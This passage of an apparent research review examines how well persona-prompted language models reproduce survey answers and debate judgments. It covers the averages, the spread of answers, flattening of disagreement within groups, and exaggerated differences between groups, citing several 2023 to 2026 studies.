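In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 imitate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each persona contained 14 demographic details. The model answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce, theft and euthanasia are justifiable.

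One study compared two ways of giving a questionnaire to a model with an assigned persona. Slow sampling asks one question or a small block of questions, then resets the model and repeats the persona before the next. Fast sampling puts the whole questionnaire in one prompt. Running each persona 30 times produced 60,360 simulated respondents per method. Fast sampling took about 50 hours instead of 335 and cost half as much. It matched the human answers about as well as slow sampling and was slightly better on most overall measures, although slow sampling did better on some questions. Researchers could perhaps also ask a persona judge several questions about a debate in one prompt, but the study didn't include long transcripts.

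Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. The full personas contained 20 details, including education, income and political orientation. Wang distinguishes a model's ability to reproduce differences between countries' averages from its ability to reproduce differences between people within a country, which a single score could confuse. The study tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, so larger models might do better.

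Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They prompted six models with combinations of up to eight attributes, such as a woman in her thirties, and generated 100 respondents for each combination. They compared whole sets of answers as well as answers to individual questions.

### Averages

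GPT-5.4's averages in Singapore were moderately accurate. Across the 27 questions, they differed from the human averages by 0.40 standard deviations with slow sampling and 0.37 with fast sampling. On the ten-point scale for euthanasia, people averaged 4.06 and the personas averaged 4.34 and 4.10. But on divorce, people averaged 4.14 and the personas averaged 6.02 and 6.24. A researcher with only the personas' answers would have no obvious way to tell which averages were accurate.

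An error of 0.4 standard deviations can change a verdict. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49, so an error of 0.4 standard deviations is about 20 percentage points. The personas could show 40% support instead of 60%, and the wrong side would win.

Wang measured whether the models' simulated averages were higher for the countries that actually score higher on each question. With the full persona, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.44 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A persona with only gender, age and birth year gave a correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, the same as using the country's name alone. Political and socioeconomic details tended to make the match worse.

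Wang concludes that the model attaches a single expectation to each country's name and hardly adjusts it for the individual. The experiment can't show whether that expectation comes from survey results or from stereotypes. If a judge is told that it "grew up in Indonesia", most of the persona's effect might likewise come from the country's name.

The models ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Most of these errors came from the answer format. The prompt gave a range such as 1 to 5 without labelling either end, and on ten of the 11 questions the numbers ran opposite to the wording. When Wang labelled both ends in a follow-up experiment, including the country's name improved the results on most of these questions instead of making them worse. A debate prompt that asks for a numerical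 score should likewise specify which end of the scale favours which debater.

Even a moderate match may not justify using personas. For each country, Wang averaged the real survey results of its regional neighbours. These estimates had a correlation of 0.55 and an average error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's average error was 0.180. A researcher who already had the neighbours' survey results would do better to use them than to use personas.

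Another option is to ask the model about the population directly. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026), a preprint from the company Minds AI Labs, compared panels of up to 500 personas with direct estimates, made by asking the same model what share of the population would choose each answer. The panels were wrong by 12.39 percentage points on average and the direct estimates by 6.27. The direct estimates were more accurate in all nine comparisons.

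Matching a published total therefore doesn't show that a panel's personas simulate anyone. Someone who wants to know how many American Catholics would say "not wrong" in a debate on assisted dying could ask a model for that number directly. Doudkin also tested three groups that have no published figures, where personas should be most useful, and neither method did better than repeating the national figures.

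### The spread of answers

The personas in Singapore disagreed with each other much less than people did. On average, their standard deviation was 24% of the human figure with slow sampling and 23% with fast sampling. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the 24% figure corresponds to about 6% of the human variance.

On seven of the 19 ethical questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For example, all of them rated benefits fraud 1, or never justifiable, while people averaged 2.51 with a standard deviation of 2.20. On euthanasia, the average from fast sampling was only 0.05 points from the human average, but the standard deviation was just a third of the human one. The spread of the personas' answers was closest to that of people's on homosexuality, with standard deviations 70% and 66% of the human figure, but their average ratings were too high by 1.66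 and 0.82 points.

The models in the European study kept more of the human spread, with standard deviations around 0.6 times the human ones. The questions, prompts and settings were different, so this doesn't show that smaller models preserve disagreement better. When Wang ran the same personas twice, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs rather than differences between people. A panel can therefore appear to have healthy disagreement because its judges are inconsistent.

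The match also depends on how researchers ask for answers. In Doudkin's main tests, respondents could select several answers from a list. In about half the cases (66 of 128), no persona selected a given answer. With two of the five models, for example, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. When each persona instead gave a probability for every answer, no answer had a total of zero, which is almost guaranteed because even a small probability adds to the total. The probabilities also gave more accurate totals on most questions, but an accurate total doesn't show that individual personas resemble real people.

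### Individual answers

GPT-5.4 gave exactly the same answer as the person it was imitating only about 40% of the time. This is weak for the immigration questions, which had three possible answers, because random guessing would be right a third of the time.

In the European study, the typical correlation between a model's answers and real answers within a country was never above 0.028, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation between people. In Wang's comparison, an ordinary statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the personas contained useful information that the language models did not use. Telling Qwen to be the person rather than to predict what the person would say made almost no difference.

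Still, a correlation of 0.210 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Demographics are weak predictors of an individual's opinions, so even a perfect model would predict them poorly from these personas. Models do better when they have more personal information, such as the individual's other answers.

How well the model matched a country's averages didn't predict how well it matched individuals there. The correlation between real and simulated averages across the 42 questions was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. But the model was better at telling individual Israelis apart, with a correlation of 0.077 compared with 0.014 for the Swiss.

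### Relations between answers

Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of opinions went together in people and in personas, then compared the two patterns. The patterns correlated at 0.57 with slow sampling and 0.69 with fast sampling for ethical questions, but at only 0.28 and 0.42 for immigration. Random resamples of the human data scored at least 0.998, so chance can't explain the gap. These figures leave out questions on which every persona gave the same answer, because answers that don't vary can't correlate with anything.

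For each real person, Kumagae and Kaneko found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers across all the questions and measured the distance between the two. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. The result, called the respondent coverage gap, is about 1 if the simulated respondents represent the population as well as another human sample would, and higher if they represent it less well.

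The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the election survey. For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko built artificial respondents by drawing each answer at random from the real distribution for that question. Any connection between one respondent's answers was accidental, but these respondents still scored better than all six models, at 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical method that also reproduced the relationships between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09.

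These comparisons had an advantage because the researchers built them from the same human answers they used for the test. Correcting the language models' answers to match the human distribution on every question gave the models a similar advantage and improved their scores to between 1.13 and 1.23, still worse than the method that reproduced relationships. Larger models, more reasoning and longer records of earlier answers helped in some cases, but no language model beat that method.

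These results seem to conflict with Argyle and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 reproduced relationships in survey data well, possibly because the studies looked at different relationships. A model can reproduce Republicans' tendency to favour both lower taxes and fewer gun restrictions without reproducing which Republicans disagree with their party, or on what. Kumagae and Kaneko show that a correlation score from earlier research can miss this difference. Their randomly assembled respondents scored 0.994 on it for the World Values Survey, against 0.995 for real people, because the score depends on differences between groups and does not measure how answers combine within them.

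### What a debate judge needs to match

How closely a judge must match a group depends on what the judge is supposed to represent. To return the group's most common verdict, its estimate of the group's average only needs to fall on the correct side of 50%. In Pew's survey on assisted dying, an error of 20 points wouldn't change the majority verdict of atheists, who are nearly unanimous, but it could change that of Catholics, who split about 60 to 40. Persona judges are therefore least reliable for closely divided groups, where people most need help predicting the verdict.

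A panel meant to show how much a group disagrees must also reproduce the distribution of that group's views. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that the model would make groups look far too united. A judge standing in for a particular person needs to match that person's individual answers, and a short demographic persona provides almost no basis for that.

To predict what people would decide after hearing the arguments, a judge also needs to capture how their opinions relate to each other. If a debater argues that assisted dying spares patients pain, the judge has to work out how someone with the persona's other beliefs would respond, such as someone who thinks killing is always wrong and distrusts doctors. In survey studies, silicon samples have had mixed success at reproducing broad patterns among opinions and have done poorly at reproducing combinations of views within a group.

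Persona judges could be more or less accurate when judging a debate than their survey answers suggest. The transcript might help by supplying facts and considerations that the model would otherwise have to guess. It might also have so much more influence than the persona that every judge reacts as the default judge would. Even personas that match a group perfectly before the debate could be too easily persuaded by it. Suppose 60% of both the people and the personas support a motion beforehand, but afterwards support is 55% among the people and 30% among the personas. The personas would then reject a motion that most of the people still support.

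## Flattening: the loss of disagreement within a group

Flattening means showing less disagreement within a group than there really is. Suppose 60% of a group would vote for a motion and 40% against, and a researcher represents the group with ten judges that all have the same persona. If all ten vote for the motion, the panel matches the majority's view, but the result doesn't show that 40% of the group disagrees.

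Flattening is a different error from getting the average wrong. If a group favours a motion six to four, a panel that opposes it six to four picks the wrong side but shows the same amount of disagreement. On a rating scale, the average can be right while the disagreement is missing, as happened with euthanasia in the Singapore study by Lam and colleagues. With only two possible verdicts, flattening also distorts the average, because removing minority votes pushes the majority's share towards 100%.

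A unanimous panel of model judges looks like stronger evidence than it is. If ten randomly chosen members of a group all voted for a motion, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the group supports it (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With a hundred unanimous members, the figure would be 97%. If real support is 60%, ten random members would all vote for the motion less than 1% of the time. But ten identical model judges are closer to one judge answering ten times, so adding more of them only makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

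### Members, outsiders and personas

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared language model personas with members of a group and with outsiders imitating those members. The study used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. It covered 16 identities, including Asian people, Black women, non-binary people, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders tried to speak for the group, for a total of 3,200 participants. Each model gave 100 answers per question after an instruction such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America."

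People and models answered questions in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The questions covered life in America for the group, political topics such as immigration and gun regulation, and tasks such as deciding whether a message is toxic.

Wang and colleagues compared each persona answer with the closest answer from a group member and the closest from an outsider, to see which was nearer. They measured closeness with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They also used five other measures, including overlap in wording. Six measures and four models make 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

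When the question was what life is like for the group, personas' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity. A phrase like "a blind person" mostly appears in writing about blind people, much of it by sighted people.

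The effect didn't appear in the toxicity task, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Even on the other questions, members' and outsiders' answers often didn't differ significantly, so it sometimes matters little that a persona resembles outsiders.

Wang and colleagues measured diversity in four ways:

- how many of an answer's words and two-word phrases were rare in the other 99 answers
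- how far apart the answers were in meaning, averaged over all pairs
- the total variance of the numbers representing the answers' meanings
- how many of five positions, such as those from conservative to liberal, appeared at least once in 100 answers

All four models gave less varied answers than group members did on every question and nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five positions. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One human participant described using both "he" and "they", and another discussed who "qualifies" as non-binary.

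The count of positions is the measure closest to a debate verdict, but it is the least fair comparison, because people placed their own answers on the five-point scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 avoids some points on the scale, the models' answers would look less diverse than they are. The other three measures treat both sets of answers alike and show the same pattern. Some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers (up to 8% in the sets that one of the researchers checked), which would tend to make the human answers look less diverse and the gap between people and models smaller.

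### Why flattening can be a harm

Wang and colleagues say that condensing a range of views into a typical one is useful for many purposes. They object when models replace people from groups that others have long portrayed as all alike. Ignoring differences among women, for example, has made it easy to overlook how Black women's experiences differ from those of White women. A simulated panel of women that returns one typical answer would repeat that mistake.

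They object separately to personas that sound like outsiders. For example, relatives and caretakers of autistic people have often spoken for them and promoted medical treatment, while autistic people asked for accommodations and less stigma. A persona that repeats what outsiders say about a group would continue the practice of outsiders speaking for its members.

Wang and colleagues consider personas easier to justify when they supplement human participants in pilot studies, or when participation would distress people. They also expect less harm in labelling tasks, where they found the weakest evidence of misportrayal. Judging a contested moral question is probably more like answering the political questions than labelling, because people's backgrounds affect their answers and the minority view may be the reason for consulting the group.

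### What ChatGPT's narrow answers did to statistics

Political scientists had already found too little variation in the answers of an earlier ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) built personas from 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. For each persona, the model rated groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants 30 times, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average fell within one human standard deviation of the real average, but the answers varied less than the participants' did, especially about racial and religious groups.

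Too little variation in simulated answers can lead a researcher to survey too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to survey to detect whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. For a 99% chance of detecting a change, the researcher would need 33 people based on the simulated data but roughly 300 based on the human data. The human figure was higher partly because real answers had nearly twice the standard deviation (31.4 against 16.1) and partly because the real change was smaller.

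The relationships between people's traits and their feelings also differed in the simulated data. Bisbee and colleagues fitted regressions, which estimate how much each trait, such as age or income, is associated with a rating when the other traits stay the same. In 48% of cases, the estimate from the simulated data differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data could have concluded, for example, that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder.

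The results also depended on what the prompt included and when it was run. Leaving out the persona's politics greatly increased the error for politically charged groups. When Bisbee and colleagues ran an identical prompt in April and July 2023, the July ratings were less extreme, apparently because OpenAI had updated the model in between. GPT-3.5 is an old model and these numbers no longer describe current models, but the narrow range of answers has recurred. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of models imitating specific people, in which the models' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

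### From a persona to the same answer every time

Flattening arises because a persona specifies little about the person it describes. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Hu and Collier's finding that the traits used in personas usually explain less than 10% of the variation in how people label texts. If the same is true of debate verdicts, more than 90% of the variation is usually among people who share a persona. To reproduce that variation, a model given one persona would have to return different verdicts on different calls.

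In principle, training on text should make this possible. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, called cross-entropy, because it rewards a model for producing likely text. But cross-entropy doesn't reward a model for ignoring the minority. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts say "yes" and 40% "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Its average penalty is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

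which is lowest when q is 0.6. The penalty there is 0.67, compared with 1.85 when q is 0.99. A model that learned this objective perfectly would therefore keep the 60–40 split found in the texts, although the texts may not reflect the population. All four of the models that Wang and colleagues tested had also gone through instruction tuning, so their results can't separate the effects of the two stages of training.

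Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, did separate them. They told models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as "heads" half the time, and measured the total variation distance between the target P and the actual answers Q:

½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance between a group's answers and a panel's is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. If a group splits 60–40 and the panel unanimously gives the majority answer, the distance is 0.4. In all three model families tested, the average distance was larger for instruction-tuned models than for base models. It rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen.

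A further comparison suggests that the cause is instruction tuning rather than extra training in general. A version of Qwen trained further on code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. In OLMo-2, the distance grew after each of three tuning stages, from 0.236 to 0.442. These were all small models, and even the base models failed on some targets, so tuning seems to worsen an existing weakness. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a similar result from behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants, where the damage increased with each generation of models.

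When nearly all the probability is on one answer, calling the model again almost always returns the same answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 20 Pew opinion questions under each of five personas, 50 times per question. In 57% of the question-persona pairs, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80% it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. A researcher who treated the 50 answers as responses from 50 people would mostly be counting the same answer repeatedly.

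### Describing a split without reproducing it

The same models can often state the distribution that they fail to produce over repeated calls. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one call, GPT-4o gave the right proportions.

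They then tested this on 100 Pew questions with five ordered answers. One method gave each question to 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. The other used no personas and asked the model to estimate the population's distribution directly. The distance from the real survey was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the direct estimates. Copying the personas from people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's direct estimates were worst, they were closer to the survey than the personas were (0.34 against 0.49).

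One possible fix is chain of thought, which has the model reason before it answers. Jang and colleagues tried a general step-by-step version and one that told the model to sample randomly by picking a number between 0 and 1, then answering A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Averaged across five targets, the distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.43 with general reasoning and to 0.48 with the random sampling procedure.

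The written reasoning shows why the procedure failed. For the 70–30 target, the supposedly random numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65. The model followed the rule correctly every time, but every number was below the 0.7 cutoff, so it always answered A. On two of the five-answer targets, most of the final answers didn't match the number the model had just written. Asking a persona judge to reason about a debate is a different task, and the reasoning might raise considerations that change some verdicts. But telling each judge "you belong to a group that splits 60–40, so vote accordingly" would probably not produce a 60–40 panel.

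Newer models do somewhat better. On a 70–30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Across five newer or larger models and five targets, sampling missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while descriptions were never off by more than 0.05. A model that can follow a stated split may still produce unrealistic personas, as GPT-5.4 did in the Singapore study, where its personas were too uniform.

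### Statistical models lose variance too

Some of this loss comes from prediction itself. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Taiwanese voters' answers to some political questions to predict their answers to others. It compared three language models with a random forest, a standard statistical model trained on other people from the same survey. The random forest's predictions had on average 72% of the standard deviation of the real answers, and the language models' had 67% to 85%. The language models had help, however, because their prompts included the population's distribution of answers.

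This happens because the best guess about a person usually lies near the average for similar people. If someone's known traits explain 10% of the variation in a rating, and a model predicts the average rating for people with those traits, the predictions will have only √0.10, or about 32%, of the real standard deviation. Each guess may be the best available, but the guesses together vary much less than real people's ratings. In the Taiwanese study, a statistical model that used only demographics kept 38% of the spread, and adding people's other answers helped raise this to 72%.

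A researcher can also use a statistical model to restore the missing variation. If the model accurately assigns a 60% chance to "yes", the researcher can draw "yes" for about six people in ten instead of recording it for everyone. If an instruction-tuned model assigns 99.9% to "yes", that probability is not usable for sampling, so the researcher has to ask the model to state the split in words.

### Asking for the split

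Asking the model for the distribution is the simplest remedy when organisers only want to know how a group divides. In the example of the ten judges, they could ask what share of the group would support the motion and report the answer, such as 60%. Doudkin's tests also favoured direct estimates over panels of personas. But an average distance of 0.22 is still large, because on a yes-or-no question it means an error of 22 percentage points, enough to reverse a 60–40 verdict. Jang and colleagues also warn that, without survey data, nobody can check the description in advance for a new population.

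A percentage also doesn't show which members of the group oppose the motion, why they oppose it or which argument might change their minds. Organisers could ask for 20 individual verdicts in a single list. In tests by Jang and colleagues, lists of 20 closely matched the stated targets, but the items came out in almost the same order in every list, and the failure returned in full when the list had only one item. The model was apparently arranging answers to fit a total, so a dissenting vote in such a list wouldn't represent a distinct person's judgment of the debate.

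### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more frequent, but not enough to undo the collapse within the usual range. For the 70–30 target, GPT-4o's preferred answer was more than two million times as likely as the other. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, it would still be about 1,600 times as likely, and restoring the 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote nonsense at 1.4. This text had more unusual words than people's answers did, but was less diverse on the other three measures.

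Even if a model stayed coherent at any temperature, a single temperature setting could not always restore the right amount of disagreement in every group. Suppose the model assigns 99.9% to the majority verdict both for a group that really splits 60–40 and for one that splits 90–10. Any temperature that corrects the first group will also give the second a 60–40 split. Temperature also cannot change which side is ahead, so if the model favours the wrong side, raising the temperature only brings the panel closer to a tie.

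Random variation in a model's answers does not reproduce the disagreement within a group, because each person's views are fairly consistent. Someone who opposes assisted dying today will usually oppose it tomorrow, and will tend to hold related views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes and added backstories all made each simulated person answer more randomly.

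### Varying the prompt or the persona

Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt between calls. This cut the distance to the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variation wasn't pure noise. Changing only spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

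This remedy is harder to justify for debates, because a judge may favour whichever debater comes first. If a persona judge changes its vote when the debaters swap places, counting one of those votes as a minority opinion would treat a bias as a viewpoint. Rewording the question is less of a problem, although real people rarely disagree about a motion because of its wording.

More varied personas help because a difference in the vote can then be attributed to a particular judge. Wang and colleagues found that random persona descriptions of at least five sentences, including details such as a cat's name or a favourite meal, produced the widest range of answers in three of their four models. But they compared these answers only with other model answers, so the result doesn't show that the range was realistic. Some of the extra variety also came from the models repeating persona details.

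Adding traits to a persona doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models' answers with Americans' answers to the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Giving personas several attributes produced no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, and most of the distortion was in a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

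Varied personas can also reproduce a group's overall split while misrepresenting its subgroups. Suppose six of the ten judges are religious and all vote for the motion, while the other four are secular and all vote against it. The panel splits 60–40, as the group does, but it leaves out the religious people who oppose the motion and the secular people who support it, so flattening still occurs within each subgroup.

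## Caricature: exaggerated and invented group differences

Flattening hides disagreement within a group, whereas caricature distorts the differences between groups. Detecting it takes two numbers: how far a group's average is from everyone's average, and how far the persona moves the model's answers. The two should be about equal. A persona can miss in three ways:

- It can exaggerate a real difference, for example by turning Pew's five-point gap between Catholics and Americans in general on assisted dying into one of 30 points.
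- It can invent a difference, for example if men and women vote alike on a motion but male and female personas don't.
- It can reverse a difference, for example by making Catholics less likely than other Americans to call assisted dying wrong.

Exaggeration alone can change a group's verdict. If 60% of the population and 55% of a group support a motion, tripling the gap cuts the group's support to 45%. Reversing the gap is worse for a panel, because giving the group more weight then moves the result in the wrong direction.

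### An early test without human answers

In *CoMPosT* (short for context, model, persona and topic), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed the first systematic way to measure caricature in text written under a persona. They adapted an older definition of caricature as exaggerating a subject's features in a way that makes the subject easy to identify.

GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each pairing of a persona with a topic, such as forum comments by a nonbinary person about computers. It also wrote comments on the topic by "a person", and comments by the persona on no particular topic. Cheng and colleagues then took two measurements:

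- Individuation is how accurately a simple classifier can tell the persona's comments from those by "a person". Guessing would be right half the time.
- Exaggeration is how far the persona takes over from the topic. The researchers found the words that best separate the persona's topicless comments from the default comments on the topic, and used them to build a scale between the two.

If c is the average position of a set of texts on that scale, the exaggeration score is

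(c − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic),

where c_topic is the position of the default comments and c_persona that of the topicless ones. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments are as focused on the topic as anyone's. A score of 1 means that they read as if there were no topic.

Every persona passed the individuation test, and the classifier was more than 95% accurate for each one when GPT-4 answered interview questions. Exaggeration varied more, and in forum comments it was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. GPT-4's nonbinary commenters wrote about identity even when the topic was computers. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific or disputed ones. This is mildly encouraging for debates, because motions are usually both specific and disputed.

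The method uses no data from real people, so it can't show whether a difference is too large. It also misses some stereotypes. For example, the women GPT-4 simulated scored low for exaggeration, but one of them, given no topic, wrote a happy review of her new vacuum cleaner.

### Measuring exaggeration against a survey

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used human answers as the reference. It built on a finding from psychology that people tend to judge a group by whatever distinguishes it from other groups. For example, people overestimate how common red hair is among people of Irish descent because the trait is distinctive. About 10% of them have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide.

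Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on ten scales from the American National Election Studies, then compared the answers with where each party's supporters had placed themselves. They modelled the prediction for Republicans as

predicted R = R + γ(R − D),

where R and D are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. GPT-4's average γ was 0.89. If Republicans really averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3, that would put Republicans at 6.8. Survey respondents who guessed the parties' positions also exaggerated, with a γ of 0.44, which gives 5.9. The other models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, though results varied widely between questions.

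Some of this may not be exaggeration, because a party's platform can be more extreme than its average supporter. But the human guessers answered the same question, and the models' answers were still more extreme than theirs. Warning a model about exaggeration helped in some cases. On a related measure, the warning cut GPT-4's score from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the real survey answers, but it barely changed the score of Qwen2.5-72B, which started at 11. All six models are older, and they were describing parties rather than judging as party members.

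### Judges compared with groups of annotators

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested models as judges, using 43,402 existing ratings of 7,210 texts, or about six per text. The ratings came from 971 annotators (people who label texts for researchers) whose gender, age, race and education were on record. The annotators had rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, each on a five-point scale.

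The 23 models all had openly available weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, each with an instruction-tuned counterpart. Each model rated a text either with no persona or after a profile such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." The researchers directly read the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the distribution of ratings that a group's annotators gave to the same text. Following Santurkar and colleagues, they scored the match as s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1), where EMD is the earth mover's distance and K is the number of points on the scale, here five. They then computed Δs by subtracting the score without the profile from the score with it, using the same group for both. A positive Δs means that the profile moved the judge's ratings closer to those of the group it describes.

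One Reddit comment attacks old men in politics for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness. Two chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one, so their distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Llama 3.1 70B with a man's profile gave (0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13, 0.01). The cumulative shares for the first four ratings are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99 for the model. The gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to an EMD of 0.35, so s is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without a profile, the model's s for these men was 0.76, so Δs is about 0.15.

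Of the four women who also rated the comment, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one the highest. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the men and the women have the same average, 0.375. But Llama's averages were far apart, at 0.36 with the man's profile and 0.05 with the woman's. A positive Δs therefore doesn't rule out caricature. The woman's profile still raised the score slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the default judge had rated the comment far too offensive (0.62).

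### Whom the default judge resembles

Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators, although nine of the 12 tuned models were closest to the least educated group when rating offensiveness. On average, s was higher for White than for Black annotators by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned ones. Multiplied by four, these gaps are 0.36 and 0.19 of a step on the rating scale. There was almost no gap between men and women. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, and most tuned models to the youngest.

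Part of the racial gap comes from the number of ratings each text received from each group. If five annotators each choose a different rating and a judge gives each rating a probability of 20%, the judge scores 1. If only one of the five had rated the text, the same judge would score between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on which rating that annotator chose. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. This lowers the scores for those groups, especially with base models, whose predictions are spread out.

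When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps shrank too, but every tuned model was still closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. This reasonably supports the premise that a default judge is closer to some groups than to others, although how much closer is uncertain.

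Default models also have a liberal lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on the same scale as respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. The most liberal models, including GPT-4o, were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The most conservative, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat, so a default model is a poor substitute for a conservative judge, at least in its opinions.

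### What the profiles changed

Adding a profile improved the match with annotators for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero. Larger tuned models matched annotators better overall, but size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped.

The average effect is near zero because the profiles had opposite effects for different groups. In tuned models, they improved the match with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where s fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 for women. Naming two attributes didn't help. The profile of a Black woman lowered the match by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.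 On politeness, the profiles didn't worsen the match with any minority group.

Occhipinti and colleagues also compared the change in a judge's average rating with how far the group really is from the average annotator. On a scale from 0 to 1, their figures include a case of each error:

| Group and task | Group's real difference | Shift in tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
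| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 | +0.047 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the profile shifted tuned models' ratings about 50% too far. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the profile still raised the models' ratings. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but the profile made the models rate the emails as more polite.

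These comparisons mix two things, because the shift starts from the default judge and not from the average annotator. The default judges greatly underrated politeness (0.38, against 0.58 for people), and every racial and gender profile raised their ratings, whoever it named. Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes whatever the two have in common. The results are approximate, since the groups didn't all rate the same texts:

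| Difference | People | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White, offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| Women minus men, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Asian minus White, politeness | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
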